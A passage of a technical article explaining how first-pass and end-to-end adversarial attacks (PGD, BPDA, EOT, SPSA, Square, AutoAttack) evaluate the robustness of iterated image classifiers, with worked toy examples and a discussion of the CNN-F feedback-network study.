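# First-pass and end-to-end attacks on classifiers that run several internal iterations

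## How iterated classifiers work and where an attacker can take the gradient

An image classifier, now nearly always a neural network, assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers pass the picture through their layers once to produce an answer. Others repeat an internal computation several times, starting each round from the previous round's result. Some of these iterated models feed features from later layers back to earlier ones. Others use a solver to search for a state that the network maps to itself, or a denoiser to clean the picture in small steps before an ordinary network classifies it. Researchers often propose such designs as protection against adversarial images, which are pictures deliberately altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. Testing this protection requires an attack, and the attacker can take the gradient from the first forward pass or from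 the final output. The two choices can give quite different robustness figures for the same model.

### Adversarial images and the standard attack

The attacker works within a perturbation budget, written ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes the most common convention, under which no pixel may change by more than ε. A usual budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, or eight steps up or down on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) points out that any measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true one, because an image still counts as correct if the attack overlooks an adversarial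 version of it.

Finding an adversarial image is an optimisation problem. Let $f(x)$ be the model's logits for image $x$ (one raw score per class, before conversion to probabilities), let $y$ be the correct class, and let $L(f(x), y)$ be a loss that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it repeats one update:

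$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{(i)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(i)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is the image after $i$ attack steps, and $x^{(0)}$ is the original or a random point within the budget. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction and throws away the size, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then clips any pixel that has strayed more than ε from the original. (The name says "descent" although the attack climbs the loss. It descends the negative loss.)

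The number of attack steps needed varies widely between images. For a model trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports a median of three steps, though some images needed thousands. The perturbation budget was 4/255, and each step was a quarter of that budget.

The same optimisation problem sits inside adversarial training, the practice of training a model on perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem over the model's weights $\theta$:

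$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that gives the highest loss. The outer minimum is training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over images and labels. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with a few PGD steps. Anyone who trains an iterated model this way therefore has to decide which of its outputs those steps should attack.

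### A general form for iterated models

The designs differ a good deal inside, but most of them fit one template:

$$s_0 = e(x), \qquad s_{t+1} = F(s_t, x), \qquad z_t = h(s_t)$$

The model turns the image into an initial state $s_0$, computes each state from the one before, and can produce a set of logits $z_t$ after every round. After $T$ rounds it gives a final answer $Z$, which is either the last set of logits or the average over all rounds:

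$$Z = z_T \qquad \text{or} \qquad Z = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T} z_t$$

CNN-F, the feedback network from *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (Huang, Gornet and colleagues, 2020), allows both readouts. A deep equilibrium model has a different stopping rule. It applies one layer repeatedly, $s_{t+1} = F(s_t, x)$, and aims for a state $s^*$ that further rounds don't change, so that $s^* = F(s^*, x)$. It can start from a state of all zeros because the image $x$ enters again at every round. In practice, a numerical solver looks for $s^*$ directly rather than simply running the layer until the state settles.

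Recent work still uses the template. *LoopSight* (2026) applies it to vision transformers and notes, in discussing earlier work, that the stopping round determines both how much computation an answer takes and which state it comes from. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a loop between the image and text halves of a model that matches pictures with captions. Text features help to clean the image features, and the cleaned image features then adjust the text. On a dataset of textures, accuracy rose from 38.5% to 54.5% after the first update and stayed there after the second. The round at which the answer is read can therefore matter a lot, and an attacker also has to choose a round.

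### Two attacks and one way of scoring them

A first-pass attack maximises the loss on the logits from before any feedback or repetition:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(z_0(x+\delta), y\big)$$

An end-to-end attack maximises the loss on the answer that the model actually gives:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(Z(x+\delta), y\big)$$

Huang and colleagues label the two attacks "first" and "e2e". To get the end-to-end gradient, the attacker unrolls the model, writing the rounds out one after another as a single deep network, and differentiates back through all of them. The model's rounds are separate from the attacker's PGD steps, and each step of the end-to-end attack runs every round. If a round takes about as much computation as a first pass, forty PGD steps against a model with five further rounds take 40 forward passes for the first-pass attack and 240 for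 the end-to-end attack. The backward passes grow in proportion.

The evaluator scores both attacks on the complete model, whichever output supplied the gradient. It runs the finished image $x+\delta$ through every round and checks whether the correct class still scores highest in $Z$. If a perturbation causes an error in $z_0$ but later rounds correct it, the attack has failed. Reporting the accuracy of $z_0$ instead would measure a smaller model.

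This separation between making the perturbation and scoring it is also common outside iterated models. *DIGN* (2026) evaluates a defence that combines random noise with filtering. In one test, the attack switches the noise off while it computes the perturbation. The finished images are then run through the full random pipeline, where robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 75.81%.

The template also covers defences that clean the image before an ordinary classifier receives it. The state is the image itself, so $s_0 = x$, and $h$ is the ordinary classifier. Then $z_0$ is the classifier's output on the uncleaned image. The classifier alone is the static model, and the counterpart of a first-pass attack is a transfer attack from it, in which the attacker perturbs the image against the static model and then tests the result on the whole defence.

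Transfer attacks have a poor reputation as evidence of robustness. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) explains that the defended model may have plenty of adversarial images of its own that differ from those of the original model. One ImageNet denoiser had 75% accuracy under its original evaluation and 0% under the paper's stronger attack. Newer defences show the same pattern. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) proposes a defence that transforms the image at test time, and reports that robust accuracy on one dataset falls to 50.79% and 1.29% under two attacks that optimise through the full pipeline.

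### Access, target and gradient quality

These attacks can differ independently in what the attacker may access, which output the attack targets, and how accurately the attacker computes that output's gradient. Discussions of the attacks tend to conflate these three differences.

The threat model specifies what an attacker can access. A white-box attacker knows the weights and the whole inference procedure, but not the random numbers that a randomised defence will draw. Weaker attackers see only the class scores, or only the predicted label. Carlini and colleagues argue that evaluators should assume full knowledge, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows its design. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) call security against an "oblivious" attacker, who does not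 know that a defence exists, "not useful". They had introduced that attacker only as an extremely weak test.

A white-box attacker can target $z_0$, $Z$, or anything in between. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, Yang, Pang and Liu (2023) built attacks on early states and attacks that average the gradients from many states. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, and they recommend attacking the entire defence if it is differentiable end to end. They also recommend looking for the one or two components whose failure would make the rest fail, because attacking those alone can be simpler and more effective.

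Gradient quality depends on how well the computed gradient matches the true slope of the target, and on whether following that slope leads to an adversarial image. When poor gradients make attacks fail even though adversarial images exist, researchers call it gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) traced masking to operations without a usable derivative, randomness at test time, and very deep computation in which gradients vanish or explode. They say the last problem often comes from evaluating a network repeatedly, because unrolling the evaluations produces an extremely deep network. Seven of the nine defences they examined relied on masking, and their attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partially.

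An attacker's access to the model is easily confused with the gradient the attack uses. Huang and colleagues write that an attacker without access to CNN-F's intermediate outputs can mount only the end-to-end attack. That holds for someone who sees only final scores, but such an attacker cannot differentiate through the rounds either and has to search by querying the model. Anyone able to run end-to-end PGD already has every intermediate output and could run the first-pass attack as well, so high accuracy under end-to-end PGD is no evidence of safety against a less informed attacker. Yang and colleagues describe ready-made attacks on equilibrium models as "gray-box" because the usual gradient formula bypasses the intermediate states. The term there reflects a limitation of the gradient, since the attacker may know everything about the model.

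### Tools for when the plain gradient fails

**BPDA**

 (backward pass differentiable approximation) comes from Athalye and colleagues and deals with steps that have no usable derivative. Suppose a defence computes $f(g(x))$, where $g$ cleans the image and $f$ classifies it. The attacker runs the true $g$ forwards, then differentiates as though a simpler function had taken its place. Since a cleaned image resembles the original, the usual substitute is the identity, which returns its input unchanged:

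$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in the forward pass as well works far worse or not at all. The gradient is inexact, so the attack usually needs more steps. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which tests an image-cleaning defence, uses 20 and 200 steps. Croce and colleagues add that the identity function can be a weak substitute when the cleaning procedure runs for many iterations.

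**EOT** (expectation over transformation) handles randomness. If a defence draws random numbers $r$ on each run, a single gradient may reflect one lucky draw, so the attacker averages over $n$ of them:

$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}_r[f_r(x)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_j}(x)$$

Evaluators often combine it with BPDA. The tests in *TARO* (2026), another cleaning defence, use 50 attack steps with 15 random samples. That makes 750 sampled gradients per image if each step uses all 15.

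The remaining tools need no gradient from the model at all. **SPSA** (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which Uesato and colleagues turned into an attack on defended models, estimates the gradient from the model's scores. It draws a random vector $v$ whose entries are all +1 or −1, nudges the whole image a small distance $c$ along $v$ and then against it, and compares the losses:

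$$\hat{g} = \frac{L(x+cv) - L(x-cv)}{2c}\,v$$

Here $L(x)$ is the loss of the chosen output at $x$. For small $c$ the fraction is close to $v^\top \nabla L$, so $\hat g$ is close to $vv^\top\nabla L$. Because the average of $vv^\top$ over random signs is the identity matrix, the average of many estimates approaches the gradient. Each estimate takes two queries whatever the size of the image, whereas changing pixel values one at a time takes two queries per value, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so that would take 6,144 queries.

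*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced **Square**, which uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. It begins with random vertical stripes at the limit of the perturbation budget, then recolours one randomly placed square at a time and keeps the change only if the scores move in the attacker's favour. The squares shrink as the search goes on. Gradient masking has no effect on Square, but random defences make it need many more predictions. The Square test in *DIGN* allows 5,000 score queries per image and averages 20 predictions for each query, so a single image can take up to 100,000 predictions.

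**RayS** (Chen and Gu, 2020) needs only the predicted label. It searches only directions in which every pixel value changes by the same amount, either up or down. The attack flips the signs of whole blocks, keeps a flip if it shortens the distance to the nearest misclassified input, and succeeds once that distance is within the budget. On several defences that had looked strong, robust accuracy was as much as 28 percentage points lower under RayS than under PGD.

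**AutoAttack**, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), combines four attacks that need no hand tuning. Two are versions of APGD, a PGD variant that halves its step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best image so far. The others are Square and FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack has become the common benchmark for static models, but Croce and colleagues warn that optimisation at test time can keep it from working properly.

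## What mathematics says about the two attacks

### The dominance argument

A first-pass attacker and an end-to-end attacker search the same set of images. Both work within the same budget, so the end-to-end attacker could have chosen any perturbation that the first-pass attack finds. A perfect end-to-end attack therefore does at least as well. The margin loss on the complete model makes this exact:

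$$M(\delta) = \max_{k \ne y} Z_k(x+\delta) - Z_y(x+\delta)$$

Here $Z_k$ is the final score of class $k$. Leaving ties aside, $M$ is positive exactly when the model gets the image wrong. If the first-pass attack returns $\delta_{\text{first}}$, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} M(\delta) \;\ge\; M(\delta_{\text{first}})$$

If $\delta_{\text{first}}$ fools the complete model, the right-hand side is positive, so the left-hand side is too. This holds for every image, so a perfect end-to-end attack cannot give a higher robust accuracy than a first-pass attack on the same test set.

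"Perfect" has to mean perfect at causing errors, which isn't quite the same as perfect at raising the usual loss. Croce and Hein note that the margin loss has a positive maximum whenever an adversarial image exists. Maximizing cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives the correct class, may not find such an image when there are more than two classes. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct class at 0.30 and spreads the rest evenly over nine others, while another leaves it at 0.45 and gives a single rival 0.55. Only the second changes the model's answer, although its cross-entropy is lower (0.80 versus 1.20).

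Real attacks are imperfect, and the argument is most useful for catching them out. Write $R^*$ for the true robust accuracy, and $R_{\text{first}}$ and $R_{\text{e2e}}$ for the two measured figures. Then

$$R^* \le \min(R_{\text{first}},\, R_{\text{e2e}})$$

If accuracy is 45% under the first-pass attack and 50% under the end-to-end attack, the end-to-end attack missed adversarial versions of at least 5% of the images. It has failed as an optimiser, so its 50% does not measure what the extra rounds contribute. For a deterministic model, a single such image proves this failure. If inference is random, or the accuracies are averages over separately trained models, a small gap may be noise.

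An end-to-end attack can fail simply because it ran for too few steps. Its steps take more computation, so evaluators may be tempted to run fewer of them. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, mention published evaluations that ran PGD for only 7 or 10 steps. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. Athalye and colleagues reject limits on the attacker's computation, because a defence that only makes each attack ten times slower is no more robust.

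The converse of the dominance argument is false. If the end-to-end attack gives the lower figure, it follows only that $R^* \le R_{\text{e2e}}$, and the true value may be far below. The same logic applies to thermometer encoding, a defence that writes each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros, although it isn't an iterated model. Its designers' white-box attack left an adversarially trained version with 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A transfer attack, which used images made on another model, cut that to 67% and showed that the white-box attack was weak. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, with a smooth approximation of the encoding, and cut accuracy to 30%, 37 points below the transfer attack's figure.

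### The end-to-end gradient as a product

To see why an end-to-end attack might fail, take the template $s_0 = e(x)$, $s_{t+1} = F(s_t, x)$, $z_t = h(s_t)$ and differentiate it. A Jacobian is the matrix of all partial derivatives of one vector with respect to another. Let $A_t$ be the Jacobian of round $t$ with respect to the state, $B_t$ its Jacobian with respect to the image, $E$ the Jacobian of $e$, and $H_t$ the Jacobian of the readout $h$ at $s_t$. The chain rule gives

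$$\frac{dz_T}{dx} = H_T\Big(A_{T-1}\cdots A_1A_0\,E \;+\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A_{T-1}\cdots A_{t+1}\,B_t\Big), \qquad \frac{dz_0}{dx} = H_0E$$

The first-pass gradient has no round Jacobians in it at all. In the end-to-end gradient, the path through the initial state crosses every round and picks up $T$ of them. The terms in the sum come from the image entering again at later rounds, and these paths are shorter. The last one, $B_{T-1}$, crosses no further rounds. A model that reads the image afresh each time can therefore keep a usable gradient even when the long product has shrunk to nothing. (Models that solve for a fixed point usually replace the product with an implicit gradient.)

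Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, analysed the same product for networks that process sequences. A matrix's norm is the most it can stretch any vector. If every round's Jacobian has norm at most $\eta < 1$, then

$$\|A_{T-1}\cdots A_0\| \le \eta^T$$

and the product shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. This is the vanishing gradient. For a layer that combines a weight matrix $W$ with a nonlinearity of slope at most $\gamma$, each Jacobian has norm at most $\gamma\|W\|$. Vanishing is then certain if $\|W\| < 1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. The opposite case, an exploding gradient, requires $\|W\| > 1/\gamma$, though that alone doesn't bring it about. As *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies* (2017) explains, sharing one weight matrix across steps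 compounds any gain exponentially.

Pascanu and colleagues state the condition in terms of the largest eigenvalue of $W$, but their proof bounds the norm of $W$, which is its largest singular value. *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) states the condition in terms of the singular value. The two values can differ. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 10) and (0, 0) has only zero eigenvalues, but its largest singular value is 10, so it stretches some vectors tenfold.

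The same paper by Pascanu and colleagues also describes how repeating a fixed map often draws the state towards one of several attractors, each with its own basin of starting points. If the gradient has vanished, the state is close to an attractor that it would also have reached from nearby starting points. At the border between two basins, a tiny change sends the state to a different attractor, and the gradient explodes.

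A vanishing gradient is hard to interpret when evaluating a defence. A loop that removes small perturbations is supposed to send nearby images to the same state, so a vanishing gradient is partly a sign that the loop works. But the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the image, and the attack's perturbation budget may allow changes well outside it.

The end-to-end attack also depends on how the model reads out its answer. If $Z$ averages the logits of all rounds, its Jacobian is the average of the Jacobians of $z_0, \dots, z_T$. When the later Jacobians vanish, this average reduces to the first-pass Jacobian divided by $T+1$, so the end-to-end attack has much the same information as the first-pass attack.

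### When gradient size matters to PGD

PGD steps along the sign of the gradient, which, as Tramèr and colleagues note, is the direction of steepest ascent when the budget limits each pixel separately. The sign ignores size, so a shrinking gradient does not by itself weaken the attack. The attack weakens when gradient entries round to exactly zero or when errors change their signs.

A gradient of size 1 that halves every round reaches exact zero after 150 rounds in 32-bit arithmetic, but after only 25 in 16-bit arithmetic. A gradient that grows tenfold each round overflows after 39 rounds in 32-bit arithmetic. Well before that, an exploding gradient can point the attack in the wrong direction, because the slope may hold only over a distance much shorter than one PGD step.

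Subtraction is more dangerous than multiplication. When software subtracts two nearly equal numbers, most of the correct digits cancel and what is left may be zero or rounding error. Cross-entropy contains such a subtraction. Its gradient, as Croce and Hein write it, is

$$\nabla_x \text{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Suppose there is one serious rival class. Once the correct class leads it by about 17.3 logits, $p_y$ rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic and the first term disappears. The rival's $p_i$ is tiny but still above zero, so the attack keeps raising the rival's score but no longer takes the correct class's score into account. The resulting signs can be wrong. At a lead of about 104 logits, $p_i$ also rounds to zero and the remaining term disappears too.

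Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 model. With its original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective without changing any predictions. Over 43 models, average robust accuracy under the strongest standard version of PGD was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss.

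Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, measure the gradient's relative error as the rounding error divided by the size of its most important term, the one for the gap between the top two classes. This ratio reaches 1 when the term underflows to zero. They bound the rounding error by $2^{-10}$, $2^{-23}$ and $2^{-52}$ for 16-, 32- and 64-bit numbers. They propose rescaling the logits by the gap between the top two before computing the loss, which gave lower robust accuracy than the older losses on three image datasets.

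However, rescaling can correct only the loss's factor, which is the last in the product. If a factor from the internal iterations is zero, the product remains zero regardless of the last factor.

### Gates, and defences that broke their own gradients

A gate switches between behaviours, for example by passing or blocking a signal. If the switch is abrupt, the gate's derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. If the only path from image to answer runs through such a gate, the product of the derivatives along that path is also zero.

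Some gates produce misleading gradients. Tramèr and colleagues examined an activation function that keeps only the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the image alter which values are kept, and the predictions jump. The gradient treats the current selection as fixed, so it does not account for these jumps. Athalye and colleagues found the same problem in a detector that compares an image's features with those of its nearest neighbours. The gradient is computed for the current neighbours, but changing the image can change which neighbours are nearest. Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness of their end-to-end attack on CNN-F to gates of this sort and to the depth of the unrolled network.

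Athalye and colleagues gave the original account of vanishing and exploding gradients in iterated defences, and based it on two cases. One was PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to shift each image towards a more probable one before classification. Its designers had dismissed end-to-end attacks because gradients vanish in the unrolled procedure and the computation requires a lot of compute. The designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid the unrolled gradient and cut accuracy to 9%.

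Defense-GAN searches by gradient descent for the generated image closest to the input, then classifies that image instead. Its designers attacked it by unrolling the search. Even with no limit on the perturbation, the attack caused errors on only 30% of images for the weakest model and under 5% for the strongest. An attack without that limit should always succeed, so Athalye and colleagues concluded that "unrolling gradient descent breaks gradients".

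They also tried a way round the loop, which they call reparameterisation. Let $g$ be the cleaning procedure and $f$ the classifier. The attacker picks a differentiable map $r$ whose outputs the cleaning should leave unchanged, so that $g(r(v)) = r(v)$ for every $v$. Then

$$f(g(r(v))) = f(r(v))$$

and the attacker can search over $v$ without differentiating through $g$ at all. For Defense-GAN the natural choice of $r$ is the generator itself. On handwritten digits this attack always succeeded against an idealised Defense-GAN with a perfect search, at a mean distortion of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for the undefended classifier. Against the real one it failed, because the imperfect search moved the images away from where the attacker had put them. BPDA on the real procedure then brought accuracy down to 55%. An exact gradient through a simplified defence was worth less here than a rough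 gradient through the actual one.

### Example A: the end-to-end attack never moves

A model small enough to check by hand shows the first-pass attack winning. The image is a single number $x$, and the model is

$$s_0 = x, \qquad s_{t+1} = \tanh(10\,s_t)$$

The classifier runs two rounds and outputs the sign of $s_2$. The image is $x = 0.8$, the correct answer is "positive", and the budget is 1, so the attacker may choose any value from −0.2 to 1.8. Both toy examples ignore the limits on real pixel values. The attacker starts from the original image, with no random offset, and tries to lower the score.

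After the first round the state is $\tanh(8) \approx 0.9999998$. After the second it is about $1 - 4 \times 10^{-9}$. The spacing of 32-bit numbers just below 1 is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so the computer stores exactly 1. Deep-learning software normally computes the slope of tanh from its output:

$$\frac{ds_2}{ds_1} = 10\,(1 - s_2^2) = 10\,(1 - 1) = 0$$

The end-to-end gradient is therefore exactly zero. Its sign is also zero, so every PGD step leaves $x$ at 0.8, and the evaluator records the image as robust.

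The first-pass attack lowers $s_0 = x$, whose gradient is 1, by moving $x$ down to −0.2. The complete model then computes $\tanh(-2) \approx -0.96$ and, after the second round, a value very close to −1, so the answer flips.

The true end-to-end gradient at 0.8 is about $3.7 \times 10^{-13}$, which has the right sign and is well within the range of a 32-bit number. The attack failed only because of the subtraction $1 - s_2^2$ in 32-bit arithmetic. The same attack succeeds in 64-bit arithmetic, although with about 46 rounds the gradient would underflow to zero there too.

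The example also shows both behaviours that Pascanu and colleagues describe, exploding and vanishing gradients. The state has attractors near +1 and −1, and the border between their basins is at $x = 0$. Each round multiplies the gradient by 10 at the border, while at 0.8 the gradient nearly vanishes. The weight of 10 is far above the range in which vanishing is guaranteed, so the vanishing could not be predicted from the weight alone.

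Several of the usual tools rescue the end-to-end attack:

- **Random starts.** A uniformly random starting point has about a 17% chance of landing where the answer is already wrong or the 32-bit gradient is still usable. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least ten random starts, which would succeed here about 85% of the time. The odds for a real image with thousands of pixel values could be very different.
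- **BPDA.** Replacing tanh with the identity in the backward pass restores the correct sign. Athalye and colleagues point out that BPDA can help even when a network is already differentiable.
- **Averaging the outputs.** If the model averaged $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$, the gradient would be about 1/3 and the attack would reach −0.2.

Gradient-free attacks can have the same problem. SPSA compares the scores on either side of the image, and at 0.8 both scores equal 1 unless the nudge is larger than about 0.65. Croce and colleagues describe a defence that flattens the loss by inflating the classifier's confidence in its prediction. They say this causes numerical problems for PGD and for score-based attacks such as Square.

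### Example B: the first-pass attack goes the wrong way

Here every gradient is exact and the first-pass attack still fails. The image has two pixels, $(x_1, x_2) = (0.5, 0.3)$, and the budget is 0.4. The model answers correctly when its margin, the correct class's lead over the wrong one, is positive. The margins are

$$m_0 = x_1 - 0.1\,x_2 \quad \text{(first pass)}, \qquad m_1 = x_2 \quad \text{(final)}$$

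An iterated model can easily behave like this. Suppose the state is a pair $(a, b)$ with margin $a - 0.1b$. It starts at $(x_1, x_2)$, and a single round replaces $(a, b)$ with $(b, 0)$.

The first-pass attack lowers $m_0$ by reducing $x_1$ and raising $x_2$. With a coefficient of 0.1, $x_2$ has little effect on the first pass, but the sign step moves both pixels by the full budget regardless of the size of their coefficients. The end-to-end attack lowers $x_2$ and leaves $x_1$ alone, because $x_1$ has no effect on the final margin.

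| Image | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | First-pass margin | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.3 |
| After the first-pass attack | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.7 |
| After the end-to-end attack | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.51 | −0.1 |

The first-pass attack more than doubled the final margin, so the model's answer became more secure. The end-to-end attack flipped the answer with a perturbation that slightly raised the first-pass margin, from 0.47 to 0.51, so an attacker watching only the first pass would have discarded that perturbation.

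More steps or restarts would not help the first-pass attack, because $m_0$ already reaches its exact minimum within the budget at (0.1, 0.7). Tramèr and colleagues call a loss inconsistent when it is a poor proxy for the attack's success, and they warn that even a perfect optimiser may fail with such a loss.

Pintor and colleagues propose automatic alarms for failures like those in the two examples. One goes off when the input gradient has zero norm, as in Example A. Another goes off when an image fools the substitute model but not the real target. It would not go off in Example B, because the first-pass margin is still 0.03 and the substitute isn't fooled. At a budget of 0.5, that margin would be −0.08 and the alarm would go off. They caution that a stronger attack may still exist even when no alarm goes off.

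Athalye and colleagues recommend a cruder test that catches both failures. It removes the budget, after which an attack should reduce any classifier to 0% accuracy. In Example A, the end-to-end attack stays at 0.8 whatever the budget. In Example B, the final margin after the first-pass attack is 0.3 plus the budget, so a bigger budget only makes the attack worse. The attack in Example A needs a better gradient for the same target, whereas the one in Example B needs a different target.

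## The feedback network experiment that compared the two attacks

The labels "first" and "e2e" come from the CNN-F study, in which Huang and colleagues compared the two attacks on the same feedback networks. CNN-F is a convolutional neural network (CNN), the usual kind of image classifier built from small sliding filters, with an added path that runs from the answer back towards the image. The idea comes from predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that higher areas of the brain predict the activity of lower areas and use the errors to correct themselves. In the study, the same trained network can look 6 or 13 points more robust than an ordinary CNN, depending on the attack.

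### How CNN-F computes an answer

CNN-F starts with an ordinary forward pass. ReLU keeps positive feature values and sets negative ones to zero, and max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch. CNN-F also stores binary switches $q(\ell)$ for each layer $\ell$, which record which values ReLU kept and which position in each patch held the largest value. The pass ends with the first logits, $z_0$.

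The feedback path then runs the filters in reverse, to generate the features that would fit the current answer:

$$g(\ell-1) = W(\ell)^{\top} * \big(q(\ell)\odot g(\ell)\big)$$

Here $g(\ell)$ is the generated feature map at layer $\ell$, and $W(\ell)^{\top} *$ is a transposed convolution, which spreads each value back over the patch it came from. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so a switch set to zero zeroes the corresponding value. CNN-F feeds back all the logits, not just the winning class, so the feedback preserves information about how close two classes were.

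The feedback stops at a chosen layer $k$, short of the image. An online update then moves the current features $\hat h_t$ part of the way towards the generated ones:

$$\hat h_{t+1} = \hat h_t + \eta\,\big(g_t(k) - \hat h_t\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ was 0.1 in the main experiments, so each round closes a tenth of the gap.

The layers above $k$ process the updated features, with two new operations in place of ReLU and max-pooling. Both depend on the sign of the feedback value $g$ at the same position as the forward value $f$:

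$$\text{AdaReLU}(f) = \begin{cases} \max(f,0) & \text{if } g \ge 0\\ \max(-f,0) & \text{if } g<0\end{cases} \qquad \text{AdaPool}(f) = \begin{cases} \max_{\text{patch}} f & \text{if } g\ge 0\\ \min_{\text{patch}} f & \text{if } g<0\end{cases}$$

AdaReLU outputs the absolute value of $f$ where the two signs agree and zero where they disagree. Huang and colleagues prove that a CNN with these operations computes the class probabilities of the generative model behind the feedback path. The proof assumes, among other simplifications, that all classes are equally likely in advance.

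Each round repeats the feedback, the update and the second forward pass, and produces a new set of logits. In the results, "last" means the last round's logits and "avg" means the logits averaged over all rounds.

### The two reasons for a weak end-to-end attack

Huang and colleagues give two reasons why their end-to-end attack is less effective than they had hoped. AdaReLU and AdaPool are not differentiable, so the attacker needs BPDA. The gradient also has to pass through the unrolled network, which gets deeper with each round.

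To see the first problem, suppose the forward value $f$ at a single gate is −2. AdaReLU outputs 0 if the feedback value $g$ is 0.01, and 2 if it is −0.01. A very small change to the image can therefore change a later feature by 2, yet the derivative with respect to $g$ is zero on both sides of the jump. An attacker who differentiates the gate as it stands learns how the image affects $f$, but not how it affects the sign of $g$.

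A smoother gate in the backward pass would recover some of that information. With $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function and $c$ for a steepness that the attacker chooses, one candidate is

$$\text{AdaReLU}(f) \approx \sigma(cg)\max(f,0) + \big(1-\sigma(cg)\big)\max(-f,0)$$

Its derivative with respect to $g$ is $c\,\sigma(cg)\,(1-\sigma(cg))\,f$, which is largest near the jump. Athalye and colleagues broke thermometer encoding with a similar smoothing. BPDA allows many substitutes, and the attack's strength depends on which one the attacker picks.

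The depth argument looks less convincing for the CIFAR-10 models, which ran only two rounds. Differentiating the online update gives

$$\frac{\partial \hat h_{t+1}}{\partial \hat h_t} = (1-\eta)\,I + \eta\,\frac{\partial g_t(k)}{\partial \hat h_t}$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the identity part alone carries $0.9^2 = 0.81$ of the gradient through two rounds, so the gradient should not vanish there unless the second term cancels it.

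Depth may matter more in a separate set of experiments, in which Huang and colleagues trained small networks on clean images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale pictures of clothing. The first-pass attack was more effective than end-to-end BPDA on these networks, which ran up to five rounds, so the researchers reported the first-pass figures. They also varied the number of rounds at test time for a network trained with five. Its accuracy under a 40-step attack rose with more rounds, and the improvement was larger at larger perturbation budgets.

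That rise shows only that the extra rounds help the network classify images perturbed by a first-pass attack. Such an attack depends on the first pass alone, so it produces the same images whether the network then runs one round or five. An attacker who knows about the rounds can look for different images, and the experiment doesn't measure how well the network would classify those.

### Training on first-pass adversarial images

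For CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues built CNN-F on a 40-layer Wide ResNet with double-width layers and trained it for 500 epochs. They generated the perturbed training images with seven-step PGD (PGD-7), taking the gradient at every step from the first pass only. Each step covered about a third of the 8/255 budget.

The training loss included cross-entropy on the perturbed images, with a weight of 1, and cross-entropy on the clean images, with a weight of 0.05. It also included a reconstruction term, with a weight of 0.1, that pulled the features generated from a perturbed image towards the features of its clean original.

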